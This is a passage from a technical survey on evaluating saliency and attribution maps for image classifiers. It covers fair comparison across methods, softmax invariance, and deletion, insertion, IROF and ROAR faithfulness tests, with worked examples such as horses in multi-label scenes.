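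Some of the lead also comes from blur, because enlarging a coarse map smooths it. When Rao and colleagues smoothed the input-level maps of Integrated Gradients with a kernel 257 pixels wide, on images 448 pixels wide, the smoothed maps beat last-layer Grad-CAM on VGG11, a small convolutional network. The two methods also became more alike in which images they succeeded and failed on, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80. However, smoothing did not help Input×Gradient on networks with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations between layers. An evaluator who compares fine maps with coarse ones should therefore report the fine maps both raw and smoothed.

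Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trend across seven networks, except that LRP localised well at every depth. These results concern localisation. Because the network takes the whole grid as input, saliency in the wrong cell may correctly show that a second dog raised the score for the first.

The same method can pass a test at one layer of a network and fail it at a neighbouring layer. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how far the top 5% of pixels overlapped between the maps for a network's two highest-scoring classes. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. On DenseNet-201, all six methods passed at the last convolutional layer, but only two passed at the normalisation layer just before the classifier. Williamson and colleagues attribute this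 to the sparse, selective activations of the convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps are active for a typical class.

A simpler possibility is that the layer used supplies too little of the classifier's input. In a standard DenseNet-201, the last convolutional layer produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that the classifier receives, because the rest come from earlier layers through direct connections. Saliency maps made at that layer would omit most of the evidence, however distinct they look. Since the last convolutional layer can supply a different share of the classifier's input in each network, researchers making a fair comparison have to name the layer they use and check that all of that input passes through it.

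### Format, sign and tuning

Methods also produce maps in different formats, so *PhaseWin* (2026) divides each image into 50 regions and converts every pixel map into a ranking of those regions. All methods then have the same resolution, but their tasks still differ slightly because the search methods rank the regions directly, while the others have their pixel scores pooled into regions they were not designed for.

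The methods also need a common rule for negative values. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients and reports its largest gains on measures that use the sign of the saliency. These gains shrink when the evaluation ranks pixels by absolute value, because evidence against a label then counts as much as evidence for it.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. One common rule in the LRP family has a parameter $\gamma$ that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Rao and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.25, as well as the limit in which only positive contributions count, and found localisation highly sensitive to the choice. Comparing a tuned new method with LRP at a poor $\gamma$ is therefore unfair to LRP. Each method should get the same number of trial settings, on validation images and with the same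 metric. Papers should also report the number of random masks used for RISE, because its maps become less noisy with more masks.

Copying scores from other methods' papers makes the comparison unequal, because insertion and deletion scores change with the images, resolution, target class, fill value and removal steps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore recomputes every value with the same settings.

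### Identical predictions, different maps

The training of the classifier can change a method's score even if the predictions stay the same. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, traced one cause to the softmax. Let $a$ be the features that the network computes for an image and $w_c$ the final layer's weights for class $c$, so that the logit is $w_c\cdot a$. Now add the same vector $\Delta$ to the weights of every class. Each logit rises by $\Delta\cdot a$, and the rise cancels:

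$$\frac{e^{(w_c+\Delta)\cdot a}}{\sum_j e^{(w_j+\Delta)\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{\Delta\cdot a}\,e^{w_c\cdot a}}{e^{\Delta\cdot a}\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot a}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot a}}$$

Adding $\Delta$ does not change the probabilities for any image or the training loss, so training does not favor one $\Delta$ over another. But it does change the maps from most saliency methods, because they use the weights. For CAM, Oh and Noh show that adding $\Delta_k$ to every class's weight for feature map $k$ adds $\Delta_k f_k(x,y)$ to every class's map.

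A toy classifier shows how severe this problem can be. It has two classes, "horse" and "sheep", and two features, one for heads and one for grass. The weights on (head, grass) are (3, 0) for "horse" and (1, 0) for "sheep". Adding $\Delta = (-3, 3)$ to both changes them to (0, 3) and (−2, 3). For a picture in which both features equal 1, the logits are 3 and 1 before and after, and the probability of "horse" is 0.88. The two versions also give the same probabilities for every other picture, because the difference between the logits is always twice the head feature. Yet the CAM map for "horse" marks only the head in the first version and only the grass in the second.

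Gairola and colleagues show the effect on a real network by comparing two equivalent final layers. LRP maps scored 65.7% on the grid pointing game with one layer and 11.9% with the other. An all-ones map would score 11.1% on the nine-image grids used in their main experiments.

LRP can be criticised here for violating implementation invariance, the requirement that two models that always give the same answer should get the same explanation. This requirement is reasonable if the map is supposed to explain the model's probabilities. But the maps can also be defended as explanations of the logits, which differ between the two models. In the toy example, each CAM map adds up correctly to its own model's "horse" logit, so each can be accurate about that logit, but neither explains the probability of "horse". CAM can be corrected by subtracting the average weights of all classes from those of the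 target class. This removes $\Delta$ and gives "horse" the weights (1, 0) in both versions of the toy classifier. The map then shows what favours "horse" over the average class and no longer explains the logit itself.

This shift changes sigmoid outputs. In a picture of grass alone, adding $\Delta$ would raise the "horse" logit from 0 to 3 and its sigmoid probability from 0.5 to 0.95, increasing the binary cross-entropy loss. Multi-label classifiers therefore avoid this problem, but not all similar ones. Rao and colleagues point out that some LRP rules can distribute relevance differently in networks that compute the same function, for instance depending on how the software handles batch normalisation.

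To measure the effect of the loss, Gairola and colleagues froze pre-trained networks and trained only a new final layer on ImageNet, once with softmax cross-entropy and once with binary cross-entropy. With LRP, switching from softmax to binary cross-entropy raised the grid score from 52% to 92% for a network pre-trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, and from 19% to 51% for CLIP's image network, which learned from pictures and captions. The table gives the grid scores for networks pre-trained with labels. B-cos networks are built to be interpretable, and their own maps summarise the network's calculation for an image as a weighted sum of the image's pixels.

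| Map | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, binary | B-cos, softmax | B-cos, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 9% | 32% | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 14% | 28% | 24% | 86% |
| Input×Gradient | 10% | 18% | 15% | 65% |
| Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% | 14% | 72% |
| B-cos's own map | – | – | 15% | 87% |

Accuracy hardly changed, at 75.5% and 75.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 72.4% and 73.7% for the B-cos version. Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient did not improve consistently on ordinary networks pre-trained without labels. In a test that removed the least important pixels first, only LRP benefited consistently on ordinary networks.

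All these comparisons of the two losses use ImageNet. On Pascal VOC and COCO, Gairola and colleagues trained every final classifier with binary cross-entropy, so those results cannot show the effect of the loss. On these two datasets, replacing the single final layer with two or three layers improved both classification and the share of positive saliency inside the annotated boxes for most combinations of network and method, though Grad-CAM's results were again inconsistent.

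### Models built to be interpretable

The table also shows the problem with comparing an interpretable model against methods that run on a different model. With binary cross-entropy, B-cos's own maps score 87%, while Integrated Gradients scores 28% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 86% on the B-cos network. Almost all of the gap between 87% and 28% therefore comes from the network rather than the way the maps are made.

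Sun and colleagues' comparison has this problem in a multi-label setting. Their classifier, Attri-Net, draws a map for each abnormality and then predicts the abnormality from that map alone. They compare its maps with those of five methods applied to a ResNet-50. On the VinDr-CXR X-rays, Attri-Net clearly led in the test with groups of four maps, scoring 0.55 against 0.44 for the best of the five, and it was also the better classifier. On the CheXpert X-rays, it led by only 0.488 to 0.475 and was the weaker classifier. Its AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with the abnormality scores higher than one without it, was 0.741, compared with 0.773 for the ResNet-50.

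Such a comparison is useful to a hospital choosing a complete system, provided that the evaluator reports accuracy next to the map scores. To show that Attri-Net's way of making maps is better than SHAP, the runner-up on CheXpert, the evaluator would also have to run SHAP on Attri-Net.

### Explainers that need training

The explainer network of Stalder and colleagues differs from most of its rivals in another way: it learns from the classifier's training images and their labels. During training, it draws a mask $s_c$ for every label $c$. The masks of the true labels are merged into $m$ by taking the highest value at each pixel, and the masks of all other labels into $n$. The loss has four terms:

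$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_e\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + \lambda_a\mathcal{L}_{\text{area}} + \lambda_{tv}\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the binary cross-entropy between the true labels and the classifier's output for the masked image $x\odot m$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \tilde p_c\log\tilde p_c$ uses the classifier's output $\tilde p$ for the rest of the image, $x\odot(1-m)$. The aim is to leave the classifier undecided there.
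- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{area}}$ adds the mean values of $m$ and $n$ to a penalty on any true label's mask that is smaller than a set minimum or larger than a set maximum.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in $m$ and $n$.

Anyone who re-implements the entropy term has to check whether its probabilities come from a softmax or from separate sigmoids. With a softmax, the term is lowest when all classes are equally probable. With sigmoids, it is lowest when every label has a probability of $1/e$, about 0.37, which is not the same as having no evidence for any label.

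The true labels decide which masks go into $m$ and which into $n$, so they affect all four terms. If the classifier misses a horse in a training image, the explainer still learns to mark it. Stalder and colleagues used the true labels to get useful maps for labels that the classifier misses. Using the classifier's predictions would have required a threshold. They concede that predictions might suit a classifier that, unlike theirs, has many false positives on its training images.

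Still, the choice gives the explainer information about the correct labels that Grad-CAM never receives. One test image suggests that the explainer follows the classifier anyway. The image contained no bottle, but the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%, and the explainer marked a region for it. A stronger check would be to train a second explainer on the classifier's predictions and see whether its maps differ.

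The closest competing method was an earlier trained explainer by Dabkowski and Gal. Its architecture did not work with multi-label classifiers, so Stalder and colleagues used its loss to train their own architecture, tuned some of the settings and left the rest at their published values. Everything except the loss is the same, so the two losses can be compared directly. The results are weaker evidence about the method that Dabkowski and Gal published, which may have worked better with the architecture they designed for it. The results table should therefore list the competing method as an adaptation.

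Computing time is hard to equalise, and it affected which methods could be compared. On 210 VOC images with the VGG-16 classifier, the trained explainer took 8 seconds and Grad-CAM 11 seconds. RISE took an hour and a quarter, iGOS++ almost three hours, and extremal perturbations, Fong and Vedaldi's search for the best mask of a fixed area, almost six. These times leave out the explainer's training, which took up to 12 hours on VOC. With 12 hours of training included, the explainer becomes faster overall than extremal perturbations after about 420 images, but faster than Grad-CAM only after some three million. The explainer did well on the test of whether each mask belongs to its own label, but the two mask searches, iGOS++ and extremal perturbations, were too slow to include, so the test doesn't show how the explainer compares with them.

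The evaluator must also decide whether to score each label's map separately or merge the maps of all true labels. For a multi-label classifier, the main result should use separate maps, with merged scores as an addition, because merged scores, like the merged training loss, do not penalise a "horse" map that covers the rider. Stalder and colleagues merge the maps when they measure overlap with outlines, which puts all methods into one format.

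### Leaving a rival out

Williamson and colleagues dealt with unlike methods by excluding them. Their method, CASE, is a version of Grad-CAM that tries to show only what distinguishes the target class from similar ones. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the last feature maps, and $h$ the average of the same gradient over the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. CASE removes from $g$ whatever points along $h$ and builds the map from the remainder $g'$:

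$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot h}{h\cdot h}\,h$$

All five comparison methods belonged to the CAM family. Williamson and colleagues left out two contrastive methods, Contrastive LRP and CWOX, because these "operate under different explanation paradigms". They acknowledge that this omission weakens any claim that their method is generally better than contrastive methods.

The exclusion kept the layer, the map format and the removal procedure equal, but it also removed the methods that share CASE's goal and kept ones that do not. Grad-CAM isn't designed to subtract the evidence that two classes share, so it isn't surprising that CASE's maps for two classes overlap less. The experiment does show that the subtraction works with little loss of faithfulness. Removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence about as much for CASE as for most of the other methods, although LayerCAM and Score-CAM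 lowered it significantly more on VGG-19. Showing that CASE is a good contrastive method would require comparing it with other contrastive methods. Contrastive Grad-CAM, which Elisha and colleagues use, would have been ideal because it shares both CASE's goal and its set-up.

It is right to exclude a method that cannot do the task being tested, such as one that produces a single map per image when the comparison is of maps for different labels. Other methods are better reported in a second table, with a heading that states how they differ, such as "contrastive methods from other families" or "methods trained on the true labels". Readers can then see how the strongest alternatives perform without mistaking the two tables for one ranking. This requires implementing the alternatives on the same classifier and images. If that is too much work, the paper should limit its claim to the family it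 tested.

### Which labels to explain

The last choice is which labels get a map. Studies of single-label classifiers follow various rules:

- Williamson and colleagues keep only images that the network classifies correctly, so the true and the predicted class coincide. In one of their checks, this removed 408 of 2,000 images.
- *Beyond Output Faithfulness* always explains the class with the highest score.
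- *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* explains the true class if its probability exceeds 0.05, and otherwise the predicted class.
- *Learn to Rank* (2026) gives separate results for the predicted and the true class.

All of these rules need adapting for multi-label classifiers, which can be right about a horse and wrong about its rider in the same photograph. Explaining only the highest-scoring label would leave out most of the other labels present, which are the reason for a multi-label evaluation. The evaluator needs a list of image–label pairs and a threshold for counting a label as predicted. For each label, Sun and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on validation images.

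Correctly predicted labels are the natural main group, because both faithfulness and localisation tests apply to them. Wrongly predicted labels have no object to locate, but they are often what an engineer most wants explained, and removal tests work on them as usual. Missed labels are harder to test by deletion. If a label's score is already 0.05, removing pixels can lower it by at most 0.05, so even a perfect map will do badly on a test that measures the fall. The VGG-16 classifier that Stalder and colleagues trained on COCO found only 45% of the true labels in the test images, so most of the labels in an evaluation of all true labels would be missed ones.

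For this reason, the evaluator needs to report results separately for the three groups. The evaluator should fix the list of pairs before making any maps and use it for every method. Within each group, scores should be averaged for each label first and then across labels, since the label "person" would otherwise dominate the average in any collection of everyday photographs.

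## Removing and restoring pixels to test faithfulness

After choosing the methods and image–label pairs, the evaluator removes or restores pixels in the order a map ranks them and records how the target label's score changes. If the map correctly identifies which pixels matter, the score should change early.

### Deletion and insertion, step by step

Most papers still use the two tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. For one image, one label and one map, the deletion test has five steps:

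1. Rank the pixels from the highest saliency to the lowest.
2. Record the label's score on the intact image.
3. Replace the next $N$ pixels in the ranking with the fill value and record the score again.
4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels are left.
5. Plot the scores against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

Insertion starts from an image that contains only the fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good map has a small area under the deletion curve, because the score drops early, and a large area under the insertion curve, because the score rises early.

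In the notation used above for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, let $R_k$ be the set of pixels that the test has reached after $k$ of its $n$ steps. The recorded scores and the area are

$$h_k^{\text{del}} = s(x^{\setminus R_k}), \qquad h_k^{\text{ins}} = s(x^{R_k}), \qquad \text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

The deletion score is therefore the original score minus comprehensiveness averaged over regions of every size, and the insertion score is the original score minus sufficiency averaged the same way. Deletion and insertion can rank the same maps differently, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency can.

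Implementations differ slightly in how they compute the area. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, average the scores after each step and leave out the starting image, which changes the area by $(h_0-h_n)/2n$. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *Supplementary material for "RISE"*, give pseudocode that starts the insertion curve with the score of the intact image, although they seem to have meant the blurred starting image. Either difference changes the result by at most 0.005 with 100 steps, but by up to 0.05 with ten, which is more than the gap between many published methods.

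Each step usually removes or restores 1% of the pixels. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) removes 502 at a time from images 224 pixels wide, so one curve takes about 100 runs of the classifier. Each label needs its own runs because it has its own ranking of the pixels. Steps of 1% are too coarse for very large images, where the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the area. The first step then removes at least a hundred times as many pixels as the evidence contains, so a precise map scores no better than a vague one. For such images, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* adds a version of deletion on a logarithmic scale.

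Some studies also stop before removing or restoring all the pixels. Yoshikawa and Iwata list papers that use only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. The scores from these papers cannot be compared with the area under a full curve.

### Two horses in three regions

Photographs often contain more than one object of the same kind, which affects the two tests differently. A simpler version of the two-horse scene has three equal regions, one for each horse and one for the background. The score for "horse" is 0.95 with everything visible, 0.93 with one horse removed and 0.05 with both removed. The background does not affect the score.

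If a map ranks both horses above the background, deletion gives scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.05 and 0.05, and the area is (0.94 + 0.49 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.49. If it ranks the background between the horses, the scores are 0.95, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.05, and the area is 0.79. The table also includes a third map, which ranks the background first.

| Order in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
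|---|---|---|
| Horse, horse, background | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Horse, background, horse | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Background, horse, horse | 0.79 | 0.49 |

Insertion gives the first two maps almost the same score because one horse is enough to bring the classifier's score back to 0.93, and adding either the second horse or the background next changes little. Deletion gives the last two maps almost the same score because the classifier's score stays high until the second horse is removed, and both maps rank a horse last. When an image has several regions that are each enough to support the label, insertion depends mostly on where the map ranks the first of them, and deletion on where it ranks the last.

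Klotz and colleagues mention a satellite scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM marked only one. Such a map could score very well on insertion and badly on deletion.

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021), Occlusion maps had worse deletion scores than random removal on all four networks tested, for example 0.350 against 0.235 on a ResNet-50. Redundancy may also explain this result. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, and Fel and colleagues point out that hiding an eye or a mouth alone may barely change the score for a face, while hiding both may change it a lot. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Occlusion, because following its maps removes pixels in blocks, whereas the random removal scattered them.

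The insertion test also favours spread-out maps, while the deletion test favours sharper ones. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) compared RISE, whose maps are spread out, with its own method, whose maps are sharper. On a ResNet-50, RISE had the better insertion score (0.554 against 0.481) and the worse deletion score (0.114 against 0.105). On another network, sharpening the new method's maps by moving from a 6 by 6 grid to a 10 by 10 grid, with nothing else changed, improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340.

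Novello and colleagues prefer deletion to insertion, arguing that the early images in deletion stay close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it. Fel and colleagues also prefer deletion. They argue that the first few restored pixels have too much influence on the insertion score. That influence is a fault if the map should show all the evidence, but necessary if it should show the smallest sufficient region.

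*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which gives 0.30, 0.00 and −0.30 for the three maps in the table. The combined score ranks the maps sensibly but doesn't show whether a map missed the second horse or started in the wrong place, so the separate scores should appear next to it. The paper also uses the Minimal Deletion Set, the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class. For a multi-label classifier, the natural equivalent is the smallest share of pixels whose removal pushes the target label below its threshold.

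### Which score to record

For a multi-label classifier, the recorded score should be the target label's sigmoid probability or its logit. Much of the literature uses a softmax instead because it covers single-label classifiers. Novello and colleagues and *What Pixels Are Enough?* both record softmax probabilities. Evaluation code written for single-label models may apply a softmax to any logits it receives.

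The earlier example of the horse and rider showed how a softmax makes labels compete. With 20 labels, the effect on a removal test can be large. If the "horse" and "person" logits are 4 and the other 18 are −4, removing the person lowers only the "person" logit, to −4, and changes the softmax probability of "horse" as follows:

$$\frac{e^4}{2e^4+18e^{-4}} \approx 0.50 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{e^4}{e^4+19e^{-4}} \approx 0.99$$

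Removing the person leaves the sigmoid probability of "horse" at 0.98 but raises its softmax probability, so a "horse" map that ranks the person highly would get a much worse deletion score with a softmax. The softmax also makes scores depend on how many labels an image has. The deletion curve for "horse" starts near 0.99 when the horse is alone, at 0.50 with one other label present and at 0.33 with two. Maps of images with more labels would tend to have lower deletion areas even if they were no more faithful.

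The choice between sigmoid and logit is closer. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) records the logit, which shows evidence that the sigmoid hides. If removing a region lowers the logit from 8 to 3, most of the evidence may be gone, but the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.95. But the logit gives equal weight to a fall from −3 to −8, when the classifier has already rejected the label. It also has no fixed range, so labels with large logits would dominate an average.

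The sigmoid probability is the better main score, since it is the classifier's actual output and has the same range for every label. The logit is a useful second score for labels with probabilities close to 1. To average logit curves across labels, the evaluator can rescale each one to run from 1 on the intact image to 0 on the filled image:

$$\tilde z_k = \frac{z_k - z_{\text{filled}}}{z_{\text{intact}} - z_{\text{filled}}}$$

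This fails when the two logits in the denominator are nearly equal, so the evaluator has to exclude such cases by a rule that does not depend on the maps.

The handling of negative values also affects these tests. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* sorts pixels by magnitude for some methods and by signed value for others. If a rider lowers the score for "horse", sorting by magnitude can place the rider near the top, and removing the rider then raises the score. Fel and colleagues warn that their own unsigned maps have a similar problem, because in images with several objects, masking a different object can cause the largest changes in a label's score. They recommend a signed version for multi-label data, based on localisation results. They did not run deletion on their two multi-label datasets, and on ImageNet the signed version had worse deletion scores than the unsigned one (0.145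 against 0.121 on a ResNet-50).

Even when computed with the right score, deletion and insertion track only one label. Elisha and colleagues note that these metrics do not measure whether a map distinguishes its class from a similar one.

### Correlating saliency with the fall in the score

Another group of tests asks whether the parts of the image with the most saliency are also the parts whose removal lowers the score most. For many sets of pixels $V$, the evaluator adds up the saliency in the set, removes it from the intact image, and computes the correlation

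$$\operatorname{corr}_V\Big(\sum_{i\in V}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x^{\setminus V})\Big)$$

The *Faithfulness Estimate* uses the map's ranking to choose which sets of pixels to remove. In the formula printed by Klotz and colleagues, $V$ is the set of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels, which gives only one set, while a correlation needs several. A workable version divides the ranking into consecutive groups of $K$ pixels and removes each group separately. *μFidelity* instead uses random sets of a fixed size, which makes it the same test as faithfulness correlation. Novello and colleagues remove 20% of the variables at a time.

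Redundancy can make these correlations meaningless. In the three-region scene, a fair map gives 0.5 to each horse and 0 to the background. Removing one region at a time lowers the score by 0.02, 0.02 and 0, so the correlation is 1. If the fill value looks slightly odd and painting over the background lowers the score by 0.03 instead of 0, the correlation becomes −1, even though the map is the same and the classifier's scores have barely changed. If the test removes two regions at a time, the correlation is 1 in both cases, because losing both horses lowers the score by 0.90, far more than the odd fill value does.

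Klotz and colleagues describe this instability for the large, repetitive areas in satellite images. In their experiments, random maps had Faithfulness Estimates between 0.37 and 0.44, although the expected correlation is near zero. Real methods scored between 0.53 and 0.81. Readers can interpret such values only by comparing them with the scores of random maps.

μFidelity is also noisy. For a ResNet-50, Novello and colleagues report scores from 0.02 to 0.23 with error margins of about 0.03, too wide to separate most neighbouring methods in the ranking.

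### Removing whole segments

Most of the information in a pixel is also in its neighbours, so *IROF* ("iterative removal of features"; Rieger and Hansen, 2020) removes whole segments, similar to the superpixels in LIME. It ranks the segments by mean saliency and replaces them one after another with the mean colour of the dataset. After each replacement, it divides the classifier's score by the score for the intact image. The final metric is the area *over* the resulting curve, averaged over all images, and a higher value is better.

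Klotz and colleagues also say that higher is better, but the formula they print is the average score that remains:

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{\kappa=0}^{K}\frac{s(x^{\setminus V_\kappa})}{s(x)}$$

Here $V_\kappa$ contains the $\kappa$ highest-ranked segments. This average is *lower* for a better map. If the three regions of the horse scene are the segments, the original definition gives 0.48 for the map that ranks both horses first and 0.17 for the map that ranks the background between them. The printed formula gives 0.52 and 0.75, which reverses the ranking. The mistake is probably only in the formula, because random maps have the lowest IROF scores on all three of the paper's datasets, as expected under the original definition. Anyone who implements IROF should use the area over the curve and check that a random map scores badly.

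IROF and pixel deletion can favour different maps. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that a method may score well on pixel deletion by finding a few pixels that disturb the network most, but score less well on IROF, which requires finding the right regions. The two metrics take similar amounts of computation, since an image with 100 segments needs about 100 runs of the classifier, as many as pixel deletion in steps of 1%.

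To show that IROF is more sensitive than pixel removal, Rieger and Hansen tested how clearly each separated gradient maps from random ones on forty images. With mean-colour fill, the p-value was 0.000004 for IROF and 0.04 for pixel removal, but with black fill the values were 0.12 and 0.06, so IROF's advantage depended on the fill. Using segments may also favour edge detectors, because segment borders tend to follow edges. On photographs of skin lesions, an edge detector scored 30.3, above Integrated Gradients (29.2) and plain gradient maps (25.7) but below Grad-CAM (35.2).

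### Removing pixels and retraining

All the tests so far run the classifier on images unlike those it was trained on. ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this by training a new classifier on the altered images. As Rieger and Hansen describe it, the evaluator makes a saliency map for every training image, replaces a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean, retrains the network and measures its test accuracy, then repeats this for several percentages. The more accuracy falls, the better the saliency method is supposed to be.

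But the maps explain the original classifier, not the new network. Suppose the original classifier recognises trains by their rails, and an accurate map marks the rails. When the rails are removed from the training images, the new network can learn to recognise trains by their carriages, and its accuracy may not fall. ROAR would then give a faithful map a bad score. ROAR tests whether the marked pixels contain information about the label that the rest of the image lacks, which depends more on the dataset than on the original classifier. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that ROAR placed several methods close to random rankings, but either poor maps or redundant information in the images could have caused this result.

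ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Rieger and Hansen put it at 25 retrainings per method and estimated that their own comparison would have taken 241 days on eight graphics processors. A multi-label version requires even more, because each label has its own maps and so needs its own altered training set. With 20 labels, the 25 retrainings become 500. Merging the maps of all labels would keep the number at 25 but would no longer test whether each map belongs to its label. ROAR is therefore useful for studying which parts of a dataset are informative, but a poor choice for ranking maps of a particular multi-label classifier.

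### Large labels and the order of removal

Deletion can strongly favour small labels. Suppose a classifier gives a label a score of 1 as long as at least a tenth of the label's area is visible, and 0 otherwise. If the label covers a share $a$ of the image and a perfect map ranks all of its pixels above the rest, deletion has to remove nine tenths of the label's area before the score falls, so the deletion score is $0.9a$. This is 0.72 for farmland that covers 80% of a satellite image and 0.09 for a town that covers 10%, so the town's map looks eight times as good even though both maps are perfect.

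The evaluator can instead remove the *least* relevant pixels first. The score then stays high longer if the map is good, so a larger area under the curve is better. The score now falls only when less than a tenth of the label's area is left, and the area under the curve is $1-0.1a$.

| Order of removal | Farmland, perfect map | Town, perfect map | Either label, random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
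| Least relevant first (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The gap between the two labels shrinks from 0.63 to 0.07. Klotz and colleagues recommend this order for satellite images, and it also did better in their test of the metrics' reliability. They illustrate it with a Grad-CAM map for agricultural land. With the most relevant pixels removed first, the score was 0.98 after 10% of the pixels were removed, 0.64 after 50% and 0.31 after 90%. With the least relevant removed first, the scores at the same percentages were 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72.

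As the last column of the table shows, the reversed order can make a perfect map hard to distinguish from a random one. For farmland, the perfect map scores 0.92 and a random map 0.90. How much the reversed order reduces the gap between labels also depends on redundancy. If a classifier needs a share $\rho$ of a label's area, the perfect map scores $(1-\rho)a$ under ordinary deletion and $1-\rho a$ under the reversed order, so the gap shrinks only when $\rho$ is below one half. If the classifier recognises a label only when all of it is visible, the reversed order creates a bias that ordinary deletion doesn't have.

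The safest approach is therefore to report both orders and compare methods label by label, with a random map for each label. Using the same image–label pairs for every method helps but does not remove the problem. In the table, perfect and random maps differ by 0.81 for the town and by 0.18 for the farmland under ordinary deletion, so small labels will have the most influence on an overall average.

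If both tests use the same fill value, removing the least relevant pixels first produces the same images as insertion but in the opposite order, so the areas under their curves are equal. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blur for insertion, so this equivalence does not apply to their two tests. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses the potentially misleading name "deletion score" for a metric where higher is better, because it removes the least relevant pixels first, up to 90% of the image.

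### What the ranking leaves out

Deletion and insertion use a map only to rank the pixels. In the three-region scene, maps with the values (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.98, 0.02, 0) get identical scores, although the second makes one horse look 49 times as important as the other. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) demonstrated this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* by rescaling a map of a bird photograph. The highlighted area shrank a great deal, but the order of the pixels and both scores stayed the same. When pixels have tied values, the map doesn't rank them, so the evaluator has to choose an order, preferably at random. Grad-CAM can produce large tied areas because it sets all negative values to zero.

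Gomez and colleagues propose three additional measures. *Sparsity* measures how concentrated a map is, without using the classifier. It is the map's highest value divided by its mean, after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Deletion Correlation* is the correlation between the saliency of each area removed in the deletion test and the resulting fall in the score. *Insertion Correlation* is the same measure for the rise in the score during insertion. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species, Deletion Correlation was between 0.31 and 0.57 for the methods tested, and Insertion Correlation was slightly negative for all of them.

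Redundancy makes low values hard to interpret. In the horse scene, the fair map (0.5, 0.5, 0) correctly gives the two horses equal weight, but its Deletion Correlation is only 0.52. This is because the test removes the horses one after the other, and the score falls by 0.02 when the first disappears and by 0.88 when the second does.

A later measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, has the same difficulty. *FRInGe* (2026) uses it to check whether the share of saliency restored agrees with the classifier's confidence. Restoring one horse restores half of the fair map's saliency but 98% of the difference in the classifier's score. Such measures are still worth reporting when readers will interpret a map's brightness as an amount, provided that a low value is not treated as proof of a bad map.

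Finally, a method can be designed to do well on these tests. *Learn to Rank* trains its explainer directly on deletion and insertion, so good scores on them partly reflect that training, and the evaluator should rely on a test that the method did not train on. Yoshikawa and Iwata instead fine-tune the classifier to improve the deletion and insertion scores of existing methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM. In this case, as with models built to be interpretable, all competing methods should run on the same classifier.

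## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

The score in a removal test depends on the fill value as well as on the removed pixels. The fill can also put the image outside the training distribution, where the score may mean little.

### The fills in use

| Fill | What replaces the removed pixels | What it leaves in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another constant | One fixed colour | Sharp edges that show the shape of the removed region |
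| Mean colour | The average colour of the dataset or the image | A fainter outline; the image's own mean also keeps its tint |
| Noise | Random values | A texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the image | Colours and large shapes |
| Shuffling | The image's own pixels in random order | The exact mix of colours |
| Patch from a training image | Part of another photograph | Natural content, possibly with other labelled objects |
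| Inpainting | Content inferred from the surroundings | A smooth continuation, or a redrawn object |
| Model-dependent image | A pattern optimised to give one network nothing to recognise | Strange shapes that differ from network to network |

Software often subtracts the dataset's mean colour from an image before passing it to the network. Setting a pixel to zero after that step replaces it with the mean colour rather than black.

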